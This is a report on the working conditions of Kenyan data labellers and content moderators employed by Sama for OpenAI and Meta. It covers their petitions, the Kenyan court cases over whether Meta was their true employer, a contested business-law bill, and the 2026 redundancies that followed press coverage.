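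The findings on moderators apply more directly to labellers who work with graphic images, such as the crime-scene photographs that Ephantus Kanyugi described. They provide little evidence about how distressing it is to watch private footage, such as recordings from Meta's smart glasses.

Much labelling involves nothing disturbing. Sama's clients include companies in farming, retail and self-driving cars, and the complaints about this work are mostly of exhaustion and insecurity, which are real harms but not evidence of trauma. An image labeller told Fairwork that by the end of a shift she felt "like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". Six in ten of WageIndicator's respondents called their work mentally exhausting.

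AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check answers in their own fields, and Dark's description fits these experts least well. In a rich country, labelling can pay well even without such qualifications. More than half of the Seattle comparison group, which included labellers, earned over $90,000 a year. Muldoon and colleagues noted in 2023 that more complex work was moving from online platforms to specialised outsourcing firms.

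In Kenya, more complex work has not brought job security. Edwin Mwaura, who has eight years' experience and has worked on prompts for language models, told WageIndicator in 2026 that he did not know whether he would have a job in a month or two. Kanyugi described a platform offering $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. Sama laid off more than 1,000 people when Meta ended its contract that year. Demand for experts has therefore not replaced low-paid labelling, though these figures don't measure each one's current share of the work.

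## What AI companies owe the workers, and who can make them pay

OpenAI and Meta bought work from Sama, which employed the people who did it. When those workers earn too little or fall ill, the client and Sama can each blame the other. Dark wants the client held responsible, and Kenyan courts have been considering that claim against Meta since 2022.

### The demands and OpenAI's reply

In her July 2023 statement to ITWeb Africa, Dark asked Kenyan MPs for "urgent reforms to the outsourcing model", which she said allowed companies like Sama "to enable exploitation by foreign tech giants". She did not say what the reforms should be.

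The four former ChatGPT workers whose petition she was supporting made more specific demands. According to Citizen Digital, they asked parliament to investigate Sama and the other firms in Kenya that do moderation and AI work for companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft, and to examine the Ministry of Labour's role. They wanted MPs to regulate the outsourcing of dangerous technology work, extend the Employment Act to protect outsourced staff, and withdraw the licences of companies that exploit young Kenyans. They also wanted health and safety law to list exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, which would presumably require employers to manage that exposure much as they manage dust or machinery.

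All four petitioners also signed the May 2024 letter to President Biden. Its demands, in Foxglove's *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024), concern American power rather than Kenyan law:

- a voice for data workers in trade talks between the two countries, with draft texts made public;
- trade terms that prevent union-busting and bind American companies to core international labour standards, with real penalties;
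- the right to hold American technology companies to account in American courts for abuses abroad;
- respect for Kenya's constitution and sovereignty.

The demand about American courts would probably change the most, because a company can avoid a stricter Kenyan law by having its data labelled in Ghana, but it can't easily move away from the courts of its home country.

Dark has endorsed only outsourcing reform in her own words. She also said that Foxglove "supports this movement" of organised tech workers, but that is general support for the petitioners, not agreement with each demand. Foxglove coordinated the letter to Biden, but the letter contains no statement from her.

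In its reply to the petition, OpenAI called the work challenging and valuable. Its spokesperson also told ITWeb Africa that the work "needs to be done humanely and willingly", so the company sets and shares "ethical and wellness standards" for its annotators. By writing such standards for people it doesn't employ, OpenAI has accepted some responsibility for how they are treated. But it had also told Time that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and labellers cannot enforce a client's standards unless a contract or a law makes those standards binding.

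### Who controls the work

The case against making clients responsible is that buying a service does not make a company the employer of the people who provide it, just as a restaurant that sends out its laundry does not employ the laundry's staff. Meta's lawyer made a similar argument on appeal, recorded in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). She said that the moderators' contracts named Sama as their employer, and that Meta took no part in recruiting them and could not change or extend contracts it had never signed. A lawyer for Majorel, the outsourcing firm that took over from Sama, added that judges did not need to look for a hidden employer when Sama accepted that it was the employer.

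The reply is that a client can do much of an employer's job without signing the contract. Rosa Curling of Foxglove told Wicker that the moderators' "entire working conditions are set by software designed by Meta". A former Sama labeller, called Grace in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), gave a similar account of Meta's AI work. She said that Sama's software recorded attendance, while Meta's own system tracked everything from daily productivity to bathroom breaks.

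Even large outsourcing firms can have little control over their work. Cognizant, an American technology services company, stopped moderating for Meta in 2020. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) says Cognizant left partly because of bad publicity and partly because Meta's control, through its software and automated management, kept Cognizant from moving into more valuable work. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), written after the death of a moderator at Teleperformance in Kenya, says outsourcing firms must deliver high output on tight schedules or risk losing the client.

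Outsourcing firms still make their own decisions. ZAM Magazine reports workers' allegations that Teleperformance paid them less than promised and disciplined them if their daily half-hour breaks ran over. Managers allegedly warned migrants without valid papers that they could be arrested if they tried to leave Kenya. Whether a client tolerated such treatment or didn't know about it, the local managers would also be responsible.

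OpenAI had less control over its project with Sama than Meta appears to have had over its own. OpenAI chose the passages, and its researchers defined the categories and answered labellers' questions. But the workers said Sama set their quotas, and Sama ended the contracts. The case for treating OpenAI as their legal employer is therefore weak.

But a company can be responsible for a danger without employing the people exposed to it. OpenAI decided what the labellers would read, so it was well placed to limit how much each person saw or to make proper counselling a condition of the contract. Sama bears more responsibility for the pay, because it decided how much of the $12.50 an hour reached the labellers.

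*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve working conditions when clients demand it. Two of the ChatGPT petitioners, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, co-wrote the paper and have a stake in that claim. But Sama's history supports it, since the company dropped whole lines of work when clients' requests or publicity made them not worth continuing.

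### What the Kenyan courts have decided

In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, the South African moderator whose first video was a beheading. He says he was fired for trying to organise a union. In May 2022, with Foxglove's support, he sued Sama and two Meta companies in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*, he argues that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour, and that bringing recruits to Nairobi under false pretences amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

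Meta asked the court to remove it from the case because it is registered in the United States and Ireland and says it does not trade in Kenya. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports that Judge Jacob Gakeri refused to do so "at this stage" in February 2023. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) quotes his narrow reasoning. Motaung had not obtained permission to serve the claim on companies abroad, and the judge let him correct this rather than reject his case over a procedural fault. Gakeri granted the permission in January 2024.

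In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating Facebook. In March, 43 dismissed moderators brought a second case, against Sama, Meta and Majorel, and others joined, bringing the total to about 185. They called the redundancies a sham and a reprisal for Motaung's lawsuit, and said Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. In April Judge Mathews Nduma ruled that the court could hear the claim against Meta, because it did not matter whether the alleged violations in Kenya had happened in a physical or a virtual space.

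Judge Byram Ongaya went much further on 2 June 2023. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports his finding that Meta "owned the job" and was the moderators' principal employer, and that Sama was merely its agent. He pointed out that Meta supplied the digital workspace. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Blow to Meta as court rules in favour of content moderators* quotes him as saying that Meta also exercised control "by imposing the operational requirements and standards of performance". Pending the trial, he stopped the redundancies, extended contracts that were about to expire, and ordered the companies to provide proper psychiatric care. He also barred Meta from giving the work to anyone else, in Kenya or elsewhere in the region, unless the existing moderators kept their jobs.

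Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) described the court's June ruling as probably the first of its kind in the world. Mediation began in August and failed in October. In December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt for not carrying out court orders. Dark told Reuters, in remarks carried by DW's *Kenya*, that the June ruling was still the most important and that Meta "can no longer hide behind outsourcers".

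On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal set aside Ongaya's orders, but it also rejected Meta's objections to being sued in Kenya, so both cases could continue. The judges found that he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) adds that they thought it unfair to make orders about the contracts before hearing Sama's and Meta's side. Sama's lawyer had told them that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for a case of insomnia. The PTSD diagnoses of former moderators became public only later that year.

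Some writers cite the June 2023 ruling as if it still stood. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes in an outline of the litigation that a judge held Meta to be the "true employer", but leaves out the reversal. The appeal judges left the question of whether Meta was the employer for the trial.

The moderators' success on jurisdiction means only that a Kenyan court may now consider whether Meta is liable. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reported that the decision "means Meta can be held liable", which is correct only in that sense. To win, the moderators must still prove what happened to them, that it broke Kenyan law, and that Meta, and not just Sama, is legally responsible.

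Progress since then has been slow. Dark told the Associated Press that Meta had used "legal tricks to delay the case", according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta then asked to pause the case while it appealed to Kenya's Supreme Court, but Judge Nduma refused, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. The court itself also delayed the case in February 2026 by postponing rulings that the moderators had been waiting for, as Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported.

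Rulings in April 2026 finally brought the facts about control into the case. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination. She had said in a sworn statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators say this is misleading. Several of Sama's witnesses must also face questions, and the court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. The combined cases still had no hearing date nearly four years after Motaung first sued.

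Thirty former moderators have since brought another claim against Meta and Sama, for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or more than 300 years' pay at Sama's lowest salary, so the figure reflects the claimants' ambitions more than what a court is likely to award.

None of these cases is against OpenAI. Its dispute with the Kenyan labellers went to parliament instead, where the company opposed the petition, according to Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya*. The Court of Appeal's decision would help labellers sue a foreign AI company in Kenya, but those suing OpenAI would still have to show that it controlled their work or owed them a duty of care. They could point to only a few months of work on OpenAI's project, while Motaung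 and his colleagues can point to years of work inside Meta's systems.

### The bill to change the law

While the moderators waited for a trial, Kenya's Senate passed a bill that they fear would prevent cases like theirs. In 2025, 35 tech workers asked the High Court to stop the National Assembly from considering the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024. Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, reports their claim that Meta and Sama lobbied for the bill after losing the September 2024 appeal, to shield themselves from future lawsuits. The workers also say the Senate held no public consultation. They have the support of the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation led by Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for Motaung and the dismissed moderators.

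The claim about lobbying comes from workers suing to stop the bill, who cite politicians' own statements. According to the workers, Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. If this is right, the government was working against the outsourcing reform that Dark hoped Kenyan MPs would pass.

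The government's reason is understandable, since many young Kenyans need work. Arends notes that officials celebrated a promise by ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines, to invest $10 million and create 2,000 jobs. Kings Korodi, a co-founder of Techworker Community Africa, told her that the state lags on protecting workers because it wants to attract such investment. In November 2026, the Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

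### Whether speaking out costs people their jobs

The clearest test of the government's fear came in 2026. Swedish newspapers published the labellers' accounts of Meta's smart-glasses footage in late February, and Sama announced the 1,108 redundancies on 16 April. Meta, Sama and the workers give different reasons for the end of the contract.

Meta would not say which of its standards Sama had failed to meet, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, sounded more resigned in TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, saying that "client programmes evolve". Sama said it had tried to save the contract, had followed Kenyan redundancy law and would offer counselling and help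 with the transition.

Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators suing Meta, said the company was punishing workers for speaking out and enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to this. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the labellers' work queues around midnight on the day the story appeared, and that Sama's staff heard the story was the reason for the redundancies. She said people then went looking for whoever had talked to the journalists, warning, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". After more than a decade at Sama, she was earning 30,000 shillings a month, roughly the firm's lowest salary.

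Grace is one anonymous witness, but the timing makes it likely that the story led to the decision. The decision need not have been retaliation, because a company has a reason to stop sending out its customers' most private footage once it learns that the footage is being described to reporters. But that reason does not explain why so many people had to lose their jobs with six days' notice when only a few of them had spoken to the press.

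The objection is therefore at least partly right about exposure. These workers probably lost their jobs because of the publicity, and most of them had no say in whether to take that risk. This is a serious problem for Dark's strategy, which relies on workers speaking publicly.

The objection is weaker for lawsuits. Meta kept buying data labelling from Sama in Nairobi for almost four years after Motaung sued both companies, and the contract ended soon after a newspaper story rather than a court ruling. Litigation can still harm other workers. Majorel told the appeal judges that Ongaya's orders stopped it from using moderators it had already hired and trained, so protecting one group's jobs kept another group from working.

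Jobs can survive the end of a contract. When Cognizant gave up moderation for Meta, it transferred most of its moderators in Hyderabad, India, to another outsourcing firm. Ahmad says such transfers rarely improve conditions, but the workers at least stay employed. A law requiring a client to offer the same people work with its next supplier, or to pay for a longer notice period, would make speaking out less dangerous for everyone else on the contract.

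Leaving Kenya also doesn't end a company's legal problems there. In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Meta argued that Kenya's High Court could not hear the case. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court disagreed because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama closed the centre three months later, and the case was still before the court in November 2026.
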